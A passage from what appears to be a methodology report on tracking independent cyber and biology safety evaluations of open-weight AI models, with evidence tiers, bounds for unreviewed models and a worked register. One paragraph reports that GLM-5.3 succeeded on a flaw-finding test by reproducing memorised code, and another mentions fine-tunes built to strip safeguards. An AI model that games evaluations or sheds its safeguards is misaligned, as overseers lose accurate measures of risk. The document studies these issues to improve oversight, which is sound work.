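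The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were available, which limited the work. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of their cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. They don't say whether Moonshot helped them or saw the results in advance. UK AISI planned to test the weights after their release, on the same basis as GLM-5.2.

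GLM-5.3 is a harder case. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners had access in the meantime.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Z.ai's partners as researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security groups, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together with Z.ai, they used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. More than 1,000 of the flaws were of medium or high risk. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who saw the launch as a sign that Chinese management of open-weight risks was "becoming more sophisticated".

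That may be right, but the partners' work does not yet qualify for Tier 3. Z.ai chose the partners, tested alongside them and announced the total number of flaws found. That total is also a weak measure of the model's ability, because it depends on how many programs the testers searched, for how long and with how much expert help. A coder should search each partner's website, in Chinese as well as English, for a report published by the partner itself. Until the coder finds one, this work counts as part of Z.ai's evidence. Z.ai also published scores on two named cyber benchmarks, 84.5% on CyberGym and 54.4% on ExploitBench, and these are enough for Tier 2.

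GLM-5.3, by contrast, reached Tier 3 because outsiders tested it soon after its weights were released. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the assessment's main conclusions, that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date and trailed the leading US systems by about four months.

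In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3's officially released weights on 13 multi-stage attacks in simulated networks. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though these were not identical to GLM-5.3's. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute followed with an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

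Independent testers can still end up with contaminated tests. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately planted in open-source programs. As Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) explains, the model had apparently seen much of the original code in training. Code it reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the code is already in the weights. An outside evaluation that uses well-known software may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar programs.

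### When the tester is a competitor

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On one of Anthropic's internal benchmarks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be chance, so the results support the claim that the two models are close at building exploits but don't establish which is better.

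(Coders could also misread the ExploitBench figures. Z.ai reported 54.4% and Anthropic about 12% for the same model. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while Z.ai's figure probably gives credit for partial progress, as CAISI's scoring does.)

Readers have good reasons to doubt a competitor's findings. Anthropic sells closed models and has restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous. Tom's Hardware suggests, in what it calls speculation, that the report may reflect closed developers' worries about losing business to cheaper models. Anthropic also decided what to test and what to publish, and nobody outside the company can repeat its internal benchmark.

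On the other hand, Tier 3 exists because a developer has an interest in reassuring results about its own model, and a competitor doesn't share that interest. If Anthropic's bias affects its results, it probably makes GLM-5.3 look more dangerous than it is, which is a less serious error for a safety register than making it look safer. A competitor's finding that a rival's model was harmless would be unusually credible.

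Competitors often have the staff and hardware to test a large model properly. They can also compare it with their own best models without the filters that stopped SaferAI. Because GLM-5.3's weights are public, Z.ai or anyone else can rerun the public part of the test and expose a false result.

In this case, other evidence is consistent with Anthropic's findings. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score of 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI may have used different settings. CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cyber, a result that Fasano and colleagues cite in Anthropic's report.

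Governments have interests too. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* notes that the presidential plan requiring CAISI to test Chinese models also treats AI as a global competition. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, the US commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". These interests may affect which models get tested, though they don't make the measurements wrong. An American open-weight model could have less outside evidence simply because no government has ordered a test of it. A tracker that excluded every tester with a stake in the outcome would lose some of its best evidence.

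A competitor's evaluation should therefore earn Tier 3 if the competitor publishes its results and includes at least one test that others can repeat. The tracker should label the entry "competitor", or "competitor only" if no other outsider has tested the model in that domain. GLM-5.3 would keep its Tier 3 rating in cyber even without Anthropic's report.

In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI also published biology scores for R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Under the rule, OpenAI counts as an outside tester of those three models, so they qualify for Tier 3 in biology with the label "competitor only". But OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because gpt-oss would appear to add less risk if rival models were already capable.

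### Reviewing a method and running a test

METR is independent of OpenAI in most of the ways that matter here, but it reviewed OpenAI's method and ran no tests of its own, so gpt-oss stays at Tier 2. METR and other outside reviewers read an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a modified version of o4-mini. They questioned OpenAI's researchers and suggested improvements. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work a methodology review.

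OpenAI set narrow limits on what METR could suggest. Each suggestion had to concern additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous capabilities, and it had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, feasible within 14 business days and possible with data that OpenAI could get. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Within those limits, the review was useful. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. This test mattered because o3, OpenAI's closed comparison model, had already beaten experts on the other three biology tests METR considered. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had inflated models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on extra material resembling the test, to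 make the worst case more realistic.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, apparently because METR considers one of the nine only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model reaches "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or explain how it had set them. OpenAI followed only two of METR's six recommendations on additional tests and benchmarks.

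A tracker shouldn't turn "nine of 17 suggestions adopted" into a grade. A reviewer that makes five easy suggestions would probably have a higher share adopted than one that makes 17 demanding ones, and the share doesn't show which suggestions mattered most.

The main cases can now be compared. "None reported" means that the testers don't mention any right of the developer to approve their report.

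| Work | Who ran the tests | Who chose the testers | Developer's control over publication | Access | Timing | Tier it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | CAISI | US government | None reported | Weights | After release | 3 in cyber |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Both institutes | Not stated | None reported | Hosted model | Before the weights | 3 in cyber |
| Fasano and colleagues on GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Anthropic | None reported | Weights | After release | 3 in cyber, competitor |
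| Security partners on GLM-5.3 | Z.ai and partners | Z.ai | Not stated | Early access | Before the weights | 2, through Z.ai |
| METR on gpt-oss | OpenAI | OpenAI | Approval required | Drafts and transcripts | Before release | No change |

### Settling the hard cases

Many outside evaluations cover a single domain. The Kimi K3 assessment covers cyber, so it does not change the model's biology tier. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also includes biology results, but the biology test measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. It is a refusal test, so it can't raise GLM-5.2's biology tier. SaferAI's biology tasks might raise it, if SaferAI's original report gives capability results and not just refusals.

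Preliminary results count from the day they appear, since defenders can use them immediately. The entry should label them "preliminary" and set a date for checking again. AISI and CAISI updated their Kimi K3 page on 12 August, so the tracker should keep a dated copy of each source it relied on. If the testers used a hosted model, the coder has to confirm that the developer later released the same version.

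The same model can score differently in different publications. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report but 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published within a week of that report. Different settings may explain the 2.6-point gap, which is nearly a third of Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment. Comparisons should therefore use scores from the same document where possible.

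General benchmarks run by outsiders do not count towards Tier 3. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 came second on FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects. A tracker can use that result as independent evidence of ability when it applies the capability cut-off, but the result doesn't show what the model could do in an attack.

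Security companies' tests fall in between. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading US models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI later found the model well behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both findings could be correct, since CAISI tested a different skill, building attacks. A reasonable rule is to count a test if its task is a step towards causing severe harm. Finding vulnerabilities is such a step, so a published result on it earns Tier 3 in cyber, with a note that it covers only that skill. Investigating incidents doesn't count because it is a defender's job.

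Outside testers have to meet the same standard as developers, and their reports can also be too vague. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page places the open-weight models the company tested on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks between its Sonnet and Mythos-class models. A coder can't match that summary to any entry without each model's name and results.

Unpublished tests don't count, however good the tester. If a developer mentions that a national institute has examined its model, the coder should record the claim as a lead, write to the institute and check again later. The tier changes on the date the results are published. The entry should also give the date of the tests, because a long gap between the two dates may mean that somebody had to approve the report.

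## Models nobody has reviewed

A model gets a tier only after somebody has searched for evidence about it, and a small team will usually have a backlog. If the register leaves the cells for unreviewed models blank, readers can't tell whether a model is still in the queue or coders searched thoroughly and found nothing, which are two of the four things a blank cell can mean.

| Status | Situation | Tier |
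|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Nobody at the tracker has searched yet | None |
| Nothing found | A coder finished the documented search and found neither a model card nor a test result | 0 |
| Under review | The search has started, or two coders still disagree about the tier | None yet |
| Reported, not public | A named source says that an evaluation exists, but the public can't read it | Set by the public documents |

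A model is at Tier 0 only if a completed search found nothing. A model can also have a "reported, not public" flag alongside its tier. For example, a model is at Tier 1 with this flag if it has an ordinary model card and a government test that only its developer has mentioned.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, could lead to more of these flags. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks, but they don't have to publish any of it if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

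Biologists have long separated species that nobody has assessed from species that assessors know too little about. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, labels a species "Not Evaluated" if nobody has assessed it against the criteria, according to a document from the Convention on Migratory Species. It uses "Data Deficient" for species that assessors examined without finding enough information to judge. *Red List Guidelines* (2025) has a section on when not to use the "Data Deficient" label.

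### Bounds on the totals

In a hypothetical register of 20 frontier-capable models, coders have reviewed 14 and put five of them at Tier 3 in cyber. The share with an independent evaluation is 36% (5/14) if the tracker drops the six unreviewed models and 25% (5/20) if it counts them as failures.

Both figures depend on a guess about the six. The true share could be anywhere from 25%, if none of them has an independent evaluation, to 55% (11/20), if all of them do.

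For *N* models, of which coders have reviewed *R* and found *k* at the tier in question, the bounds are

k / N ≤ true share ≤ (k + N − R) / N

The width of this range is (N − R)/N, the share of models that nobody has reviewed. Here it is 30 percentage points. Each further review narrows the range by five points, whatever the coder finds.

The true share is also a weighted average of the share among reviewed models and the unknown share *q* among unreviewed ones:

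true share = (R/N) × (k/R) + ((N − R)/N) × q

This equals 36% only if *q* is also 36%. *Partial Identification*, a set of teaching notes on such bounds, makes the same point about the chance that a house would sell if it were listed. The notes show that the range narrows to a single number if the missing cases resemble the observed ones, but the data can't show whether they do.

The economist Charles Manski did much to develop this way of handling missing data. Horowitz and Manski (1995) studied surveys in which some people don't answer. They argued that, except in special cases, a single figure for the whole population requires untestable assumptions, but that researchers can calculate bounds without them.

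*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied the idea early in the pandemic, when most people had not taken a test. Official infection rates counted only confirmed cases, in effect treating untested people as uninfected. Manski and Molinari found that the true rate might be substantially higher than reported, and that in Italy the share of infected people who died was substantially lower than reported. A tracker that counts unreviewed models as failures makes the same mistake.

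Their analysis also allowed for tests that gave the wrong result. A tracker's searches can also be wrong, but the simple bounds assume that every completed review is correct. If coders overlooked one independent evaluation among the 14 reviewed models, the true share could be as high as 12/20, or 60%.

Trackers cover only published evidence. Casper and colleagues warn that a test may have been run even if a report doesn't mention it. A tracker therefore can't set a useful upper bound on the share of models that outsiders have tested privately.

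The IUCN's statistics show that the method works for a public register. For each major group of species, IUCN (2016) gives a lower, a best and an upper estimate of the share under threat. The lower estimate counts Data Deficient species as not threatened, the best estimate leaves them out, and the upper estimate counts them all as threatened. For 20 living species, with five threatened and six Data Deficient, the estimates would be 25%, 36% and 55%. (These cover only species that the IUCN has assessed, so species nobody has looked at are a further gap.)

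A tracker should hesitate to call its middle figure the "best estimate", because its unreviewed models probably differ from the reviewed ones. It could also require minimum coverage before it publishes a single percentage. Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) shows a share only for groups with more than 80% of species assessed. The hypothetical register, at 70% coverage, would not qualify. Assessors have covered only about 7% of all species, and NECCA's *IUCN Red List*, a Greek government page, explains that the IUCN gives no overall estimate for this reason.

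### Why the gaps are not random

Researchers often leave out incomplete cases. *Partial Identification under MNAR Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 40% of papers in top economics journals report missing data, and that about 70% of these drop the affected observations. Dropping them doesn't bias an average if the gaps are random, but often the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself. The paper gives the example of earnings surveys, in which people with very low and very high earnings are the least likely to answer.

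A tracker's backlog is likely to contain many new releases, which outsiders have had little time to test. It will also contain many models from smaller developers, whose documents are harder to find. Outside testers tend to choose the leading models instead, as AISI did for its cyber study. If the six unreviewed models were mostly of these kinds, perhaps one of them would have an independent evaluation. The true share would then be 30%, rather than the 36% calculated by leaving out the unreviewed models.

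Documentation in Chinese can make the figure too low instead. A team without a Chinese reader may postpone models documented mainly in Chinese, but these include some of the models that outsiders most want to test, as the several evaluations of GLM-5.3 show. If four of the six unreviewed models had independent evaluations, the true share would be 45%. No standard correction works for both kinds of gap.

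The language problem can also make a completed review wrong. A coder who searches only in English may put a model at Tier 1 when its developer has published test results in Chinese. This error is worse than a blank entry because the review looks finished and nobody has a reason to check it.

A tracker can narrow the range by making an explicit assumption. If its staff assume that unreviewed models are no more likely than reviewed ones to have an independent evaluation, the upper bound falls from 55% to 36%. This assumption would be reasonable for a backlog of obscure new releases, but not for one full of well-known Chinese models.

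When the backlog of unreviewed models is long, it is better to review a random sample of them. Survey researchers have used this approach since the 1940s (Coppock et al., 2017). They send out a cheap survey, draw a random sample of the people who didn't answer, and spend heavily trying to reach everyone in that sample.

Suppose a larger register has 200 models, of which coders have reviewed 140 and put 50 at Tier 3. They draw 20 of the 60 unreviewed models at random and find that four have independent evaluations. This suggests that about 12 of the 60 do, for a total of 62 out of 200, or 31%. The 95% interval is roughly 27% to 38%, compared with bounds of 25% to 55% before the sample. If coders can't finish some of the sampled reviews, they can apply the worst-case bounds to those models alone, as Coppock and colleagues propose for experiments with missing outcomes.

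Random sampling conflicts with the advice to start with the models that seem most dangerous, but a tracker can review those first and then sample randomly from the rest. It must not treat the first group as typical of unreviewed models. A register of 20 models with six left to review doesn't need a sample, because its staff can review all six.

### Delay after release

Recent models can look neglected even in a complete set of reviews, because outside testers need time to design tests, run them, check the results and write a report. The European Commission's code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days (about four weeks) for most risks and methods, and publication may take longer.

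CAISI published its GLM-5.2 results 31 days after the model's release, and its GLM-5.3 results about three weeks after the weights came out. Japan's AI Safety Institute took about two months to publish its results on GLM-5.3. These were among the most closely watched open-weight models, so results for less prominent ones probably take longer. A model that came out two weeks ago is unlikely to have reached Tier 3 unless testers had access before its release.

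Trackers can fix this by comparing models at the same age. In this invented example, the tracker finishes searching on 31 December and compares ten models from early in the year with ten later ones.

| Release of the weights | Independent evaluation by 31 December | Independent evaluation within 60 days of release |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| August to October | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

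Independent testing improved from 30% to 50% when models are compared at the same age. The year-end figures show an apparent decline from 70% to 60% only because testers have had many more months to get to the older models.

A model's age should start on the day the public could first download its weights, and an evaluation's date should be the day its results were published. An evaluation published before the weights counts as day zero. A 60-day comparison should exclude models less than 60 days old, because their outcomes at 60 days are not yet known.

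The date of the tracker's last search also matters. If a coder last looked for evidence 20 days after a release, the register can't show whether anyone had evaluated the model by day 60, however old the model is now. The tracker has to search again after day 60 before it includes the model. Late additions to Epoch's list cause less trouble, since a coder can still work out from the publication dates what was available on day 60.

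Dropping every young model wastes some information. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients join a study at different times, and they often use the Kaplan–Meier method. For example, ten models might all have been out for at least 30 days, with two evaluated in their first 30 days. Of the other eight, three came out exactly 30 days ago, so nothing more is known about them. The other five have been out for 90 days, and two of them were evaluated between day 30 and day 90.

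At day 30, 80% of the models had no evaluation. Of the five unevaluated models that could be followed to day 90, 60% still had none. This gives an estimated 48% without an evaluation at day 90 (0.8 × 0.6) and 52% with one. Counting the three youngest models as unevaluated would lower the 52% to 40%. The method assumes that the young models will be evaluated at the same rate as the older ones, and with ten models the estimate is very rough.

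### A search protocol

Two trackers that search in different places will assign different tiers to the same model, so the search protocol has to be public and identical for every entry. It starts with a cut-off date, and evidence published after that date goes into the next edition. Without a common date, the models that coders reviewed last would have had more time to accumulate evidence.

Coders start with the developer's own documents and check for later versions, because developers sometimes add results after release. They then search for the model's name in the full text of publications by government institutes, nonprofit testers, security companies and rival developers, because a report on one model may include results for another. For example, a coder who looked only for reports about Kimi K2 would miss its biology results in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

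The search should cover English, the developer's own language and the languages of the main national institutes. It should also cover every name in use, since Z.ai, for example, often appears in the press as Zhipu. Machine translation is good enough to find a document, but someone who reads the language should confirm what it says before the tracker uses it to assign a tier, because a mistranslation could make a planned test look like a completed one.

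A second coder then repeats the search without seeing the first one's results. The overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many documents both missed. Say coder A finds 12 relevant documents across the register, coder B finds 10, and eight appear on both lists. B found eight of A's 12 documents, or two-thirds. If B also found two-thirds of all relevant documents, the total is 10 ÷ 2/3 = 15. Together the coders found 14, so they probably missed about one. Ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures in the same way. With documents, the estimated total tends to be too low because both coders find the easy ones.

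#### Measuring agreement

Both coders also assign tiers separately, and the tracker should measure their agreement before they discuss any differences. The simple percentage can mislead when one tier is very common, because two careless coders would often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

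A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, as with Krippendorff's alpha, which Reuel and colleagues used. In this example, two coders assign tiers to 20 entries and agree on 16.

| | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 2 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Coder B | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

To find the chance agreement, multiply the two coders' counts for each tier, add the products and divide by 20²:

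(2×3 + 10×9 + 3×4 + 5×4) / 400 = 0.32

Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.71, which most researchers would consider good. If both coders had instead put 18 of the 20 entries at Tier 1, chance would produce 82% agreement. The same 16 matches would then give a kappa slightly below zero.

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between Tier 0 and Tier 3 the same as one between Tier 0 and Tier 1. Weighted kappa penalises the larger disagreement more, and Krippendorff's alpha can too. With only 20 entries, any of these figures could change a lot if the coders disagreed about two more models. The tracker should therefore also publish the disagreements and how the coders settled them. A third person can decide any they can't settle.

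#### Submissions from developers

Developers and outside testers should be able to submit evidence the search missed. A short form is enough, with the exact model version, the risk domain, the document and its publication date. The document has to be public or become public, and coders judge it by the same rules as all other evidence. Before each edition, the tracker can also send developers their draft entries and allow, say, 20 business days for corrections. Every developer should get the same request on the same day, including those that ignored the previous one.

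An open submission route will improve the record of some developers more than others, because large companies have staff to fill in forms and a university group may not. The tracker should log which evidence came from a submission. It also shouldn't review a model sooner because its developer sent something in. If it did, the reviewed models would increasingly be those with good evidence, and a percentage based on them alone would be too high.

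### When evidence for one version covers another

Coders looking for an evaluation of one model will often find an evaluation of a closely related model instead. The EU code covers a similar situation by letting a developer do less work on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The comparison is between single versions and applies to one risk at a time.

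The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
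2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no differences, for instance in design, abilities or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may not need to repeat everything for Sonnet.

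METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, gives a procedure for applying the rule. The developer runs lighter tests to confirm that the new model stays within the established limits, records its reasons, watches for unexpected abilities, and still fully assesses any risk where the models differ.

This rule makes sense for deciding how much work a developer must do, but a tracker can't use it to assign tiers. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the full assessment. A tracker that copied the rule could therefore base one model's tier on another's when neither has a published evaluation. Outsiders also seldom know enough about a model's training to check the third condition. And a closed model is a poor reference for an open one, because its safety depends partly on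 its safeguards. The code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of risk.

A register works better with a stricter rule that carries a tier over only to copies of the same weights. For other versions of a model, the entry has a link to the related evaluation and a note on what can be inferred from it.

| Untested version | Does the tier carry over? | What the related evaluation can show |
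|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Yes | Nearly the same abilities, perhaps slightly weaker |
| New checkpoint | No | A minimum, if the new version is stronger |
| Smaller size | No | A maximum, if the smaller model scores no higher |
| Outside fine-tune | No | Depends on whether testers modified the parent |

A quantised copy stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 60 at four bits. Compression usually reduces ability somewhat, so an evaluation of the original is a reasonable guide to the upper limit of the copy's ability. An evaluation of a heavily compressed copy is a less reliable guide to the original, which may be more capable. The entry should mention when testers used such a copy, unless they checked, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, that it reproduced the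 developer's own scores.

New checkpoints can be much stronger than the versions they replace. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored six points higher on Epoch's index than the April original, so it would fail the code's second condition. Alarming results from an old evaluation are still useful, since a stronger successor can probably do whatever its predecessor did, but reassuring results carry over only to weaker versions.

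A smaller model isn't always weaker, though. The July version of V4 Flash, the smaller DeepSeek model, scored 154.4, five points more than the larger V4 Pro from April. Before using a larger model's results as a maximum, the coder should compare both models on a general index and on at least one test in the risk domain. The copy of the code on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page specifies both kinds of benchmark, whereas the PDF refers only to relevant ones.

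A tracker should always compare a new version with the version that somebody tested. If it accepted any version that scored at most one point above the previous one, then after six updates it could be applying the evaluation to a model six points stronger than the one tested. The EU code seems to prevent such chains for newer models, because a model that skipped part of the assessment can't itself be used as a reference.

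Fine-tunes are the hardest models to track. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries. Nobody can evaluate all of these. If testers removed the parent model's refusals before measuring its abilities, their result is a fair guide to a fine-tune that only removes refusals. A test of the unmodified parent may be a poor guide. Either way, a fine-tune trained to be better at hacking or biology needs its own evaluation.

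### What to assume about unreviewed models

There is a serious case for counting unreviewed models as Tier 0. Developers choose to release weights that nobody can recall, so they should have to show that somebody has tested the model. A developer that objects to a Tier 0 rating can send in evidence, which takes far less effort than training a model. If unreviewed models carry no tier, a company may escape criticism for months because its poor documentation is hard to search. The EU code places a similar burden on its signatories, who have to do the full assessment unless they can show that a lighter one is enough.

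The objection is that Tier 0 would then be false in some cases, because Tier 0 means that a documented search found nothing, and nobody has searched. The developer may have published a thorough evaluation on the day of release, in which case the rating would put pressure on a company that has already done what the tracker is meant to encourage.

The totals would also depend on the tracker's staffing. In the hypothetical register, 5 of the 20 models (25%) have a known independent evaluation. If the tracker added 20 more models and reviewed none of them, the figure would fall to 12.5%, even though testing had not changed. A developer could then fairly dismiss its Tier 0 rating as a sign of the tracker's backlog, and the tier would no longer work as a criticism of companies that really publish nothing.

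Leaving unreviewed models out of the tiers is the better default. Advocates of the stricter approach lose little, because the lower bound already shows what the total would be if every unreviewed model lacked the evidence. The tracker can still put pressure on developers by recording when it asked for evidence and whether they replied. To keep its own reviews prompt, it should also show how many days each model has gone unreviewed and mark the entry "review overdue" after a set limit, perhaps 60 days.

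## Reporting the results, with a worked register

The register below covers nine leading open-weight releases as they stood on 3 December 2026. It shows how the rules for cut-offs, tiers and unreviewed models work together. It uses two cut-offs, twelve months and six months behind the best closed model, to show how much the choice of cut-off changes the totals.

### Which releases qualify

The register measures each release's lag as the number of days from the release of the first closed model with at least the same score to 3 December 2026. Kimi K3's lag was 273 days, because GPT-5.4 Pro had reached its score on 5 March.

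| Release | Weights public | Index score | Behind the closed frontier | 12-month cut-off | 6-month cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Promised by 4 November | 46 (Artificial Analysis v5, 27 October) | 93 days | Pass | Pass |
| Ergo (Amazon) | By 3 December | Lag only (Progress Index, 3 December) | 177 days | Pass | Pass |
| Mistral Large 4 | By 1 November | None collected | Unknown | Provisional pass | Not settled |
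| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Promised by 27 July | 157.3 (Epoch, 1 September) | 273 days | Pass | Fail |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 4 September | 32 (Artificial Analysis v5, 27 October) | Similar to Kimi K3 | Provisional pass | Provisional fail |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | October | 32 (Artificial Analysis v5, 27 October) | Similar to GLM-5.3 | Provisional pass | Provisional fail |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June | 51 (Artificial Analysis v4, mid-2026) | About nine months | Provisional pass | Provisional fail |
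| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | August | 155.2 (Epoch, 1 September) | 301 days | Pass | Fail |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | 24 April | 149.2 (Epoch, 1 September) | 483 days | Fail | Fail |

The lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are Raschka's, based on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, while those for Kimi K3 and V4 Pro come from Epoch's September data. Each comparison uses only one index, but the two indices might give different results for the same model. A working tracker should take all its lags from one index as soon as it can.

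The provisional entries depend on weaker comparisons. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 roughly tied with Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, so it gets the same status. V4.1 Flash in turn tied with GLM-5.3 in October. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives GLM-5.2's score as 51. The estimate that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind grows to about nine months by December if counted from its release in June. Mistral claims that Large 4 does about as well on the index as the best open model, which is enough for the longer cut-off but not the shorter one.

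It can be hard to confirm that weights are public. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index, it called Kimi K3.1 Pro the top open-weight model and noted that Moonshot had not yet released the weights. 杨 (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that Moonshot had promised them by 4 November. Raschka counts the model as open-weight in December, so the register includes it, but a coder should still replace the promised date with the one on the download page. GLM-5.3's date is uncertain too. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of 817 open models, gives 4 September, although Z.ai's two-week delay should have ended on 28 August.

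Qwen3.8 Max is missing because nothing found so far confirms that Alibaba has published its weights. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, is available on Hugging Face, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. The register has no index score for that model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra or Meta's Muse Glimmer. All four stay on the candidate list as "not yet scored" and "unreviewed".

### What evidence exists

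| Release | Cyber tier | Basis | Biology tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unreviewed | | Unreviewed |
| Ergo | Unreviewed | | Unreviewed |
| Mistral Large 4 | Under review | Developer's claims, seen only in a news report | Unreviewed |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | Joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, July | Unreviewed |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 | Epoch AI's exploit tests, October | Unreviewed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | Unreviewed | | Unreviewed |
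| GLM-5.2 | 3 | CAISI's assessment, July | Under review |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | Unreviewed | | Unreviewed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | 3 | UK AISI's cyber study, July | Unreviewed |

Three of the unreviewed releases, K3.1 Pro, the August version of V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, have close relatives that outsiders have tested, but they don't inherit those tiers. (Anthropic tested a version of V4.1 Flash in September, before the October weights existed.)

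Mistral Large 4 is the hardest case. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report, the model scores 51% on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds, reproduces and safely fixes software flaws. Finding and reproducing flaws are steps towards an attack, so this would be a usable result. The model belongs at Tier 3 if Artificial Analysis ran the tests and published the result itself, but at Tier 2 if only Mistral has published the score. A coder has to find the original documents before deciding. Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three tests, but refusal rates don't count towards a tier.

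In biology, GLM-5.2 is under review until a coder has read SaferAI's original report. Nobody has finished a biology search for any of the nine releases, so the register doesn't support any claim about how many have been tested by outsiders in that domain.

All four completed cyber reviews ended in Tier 3, partly because that tier takes less searching to establish. One document is enough to put a model in Tier 3, whereas a lower tier requires a finished search that found nothing better, so an incomplete register tends to fill with Tier 3 entries first. A tracker that calculated the share from reviewed models alone would report that outsiders had tested 100% of them.

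### The totals under each cut-off

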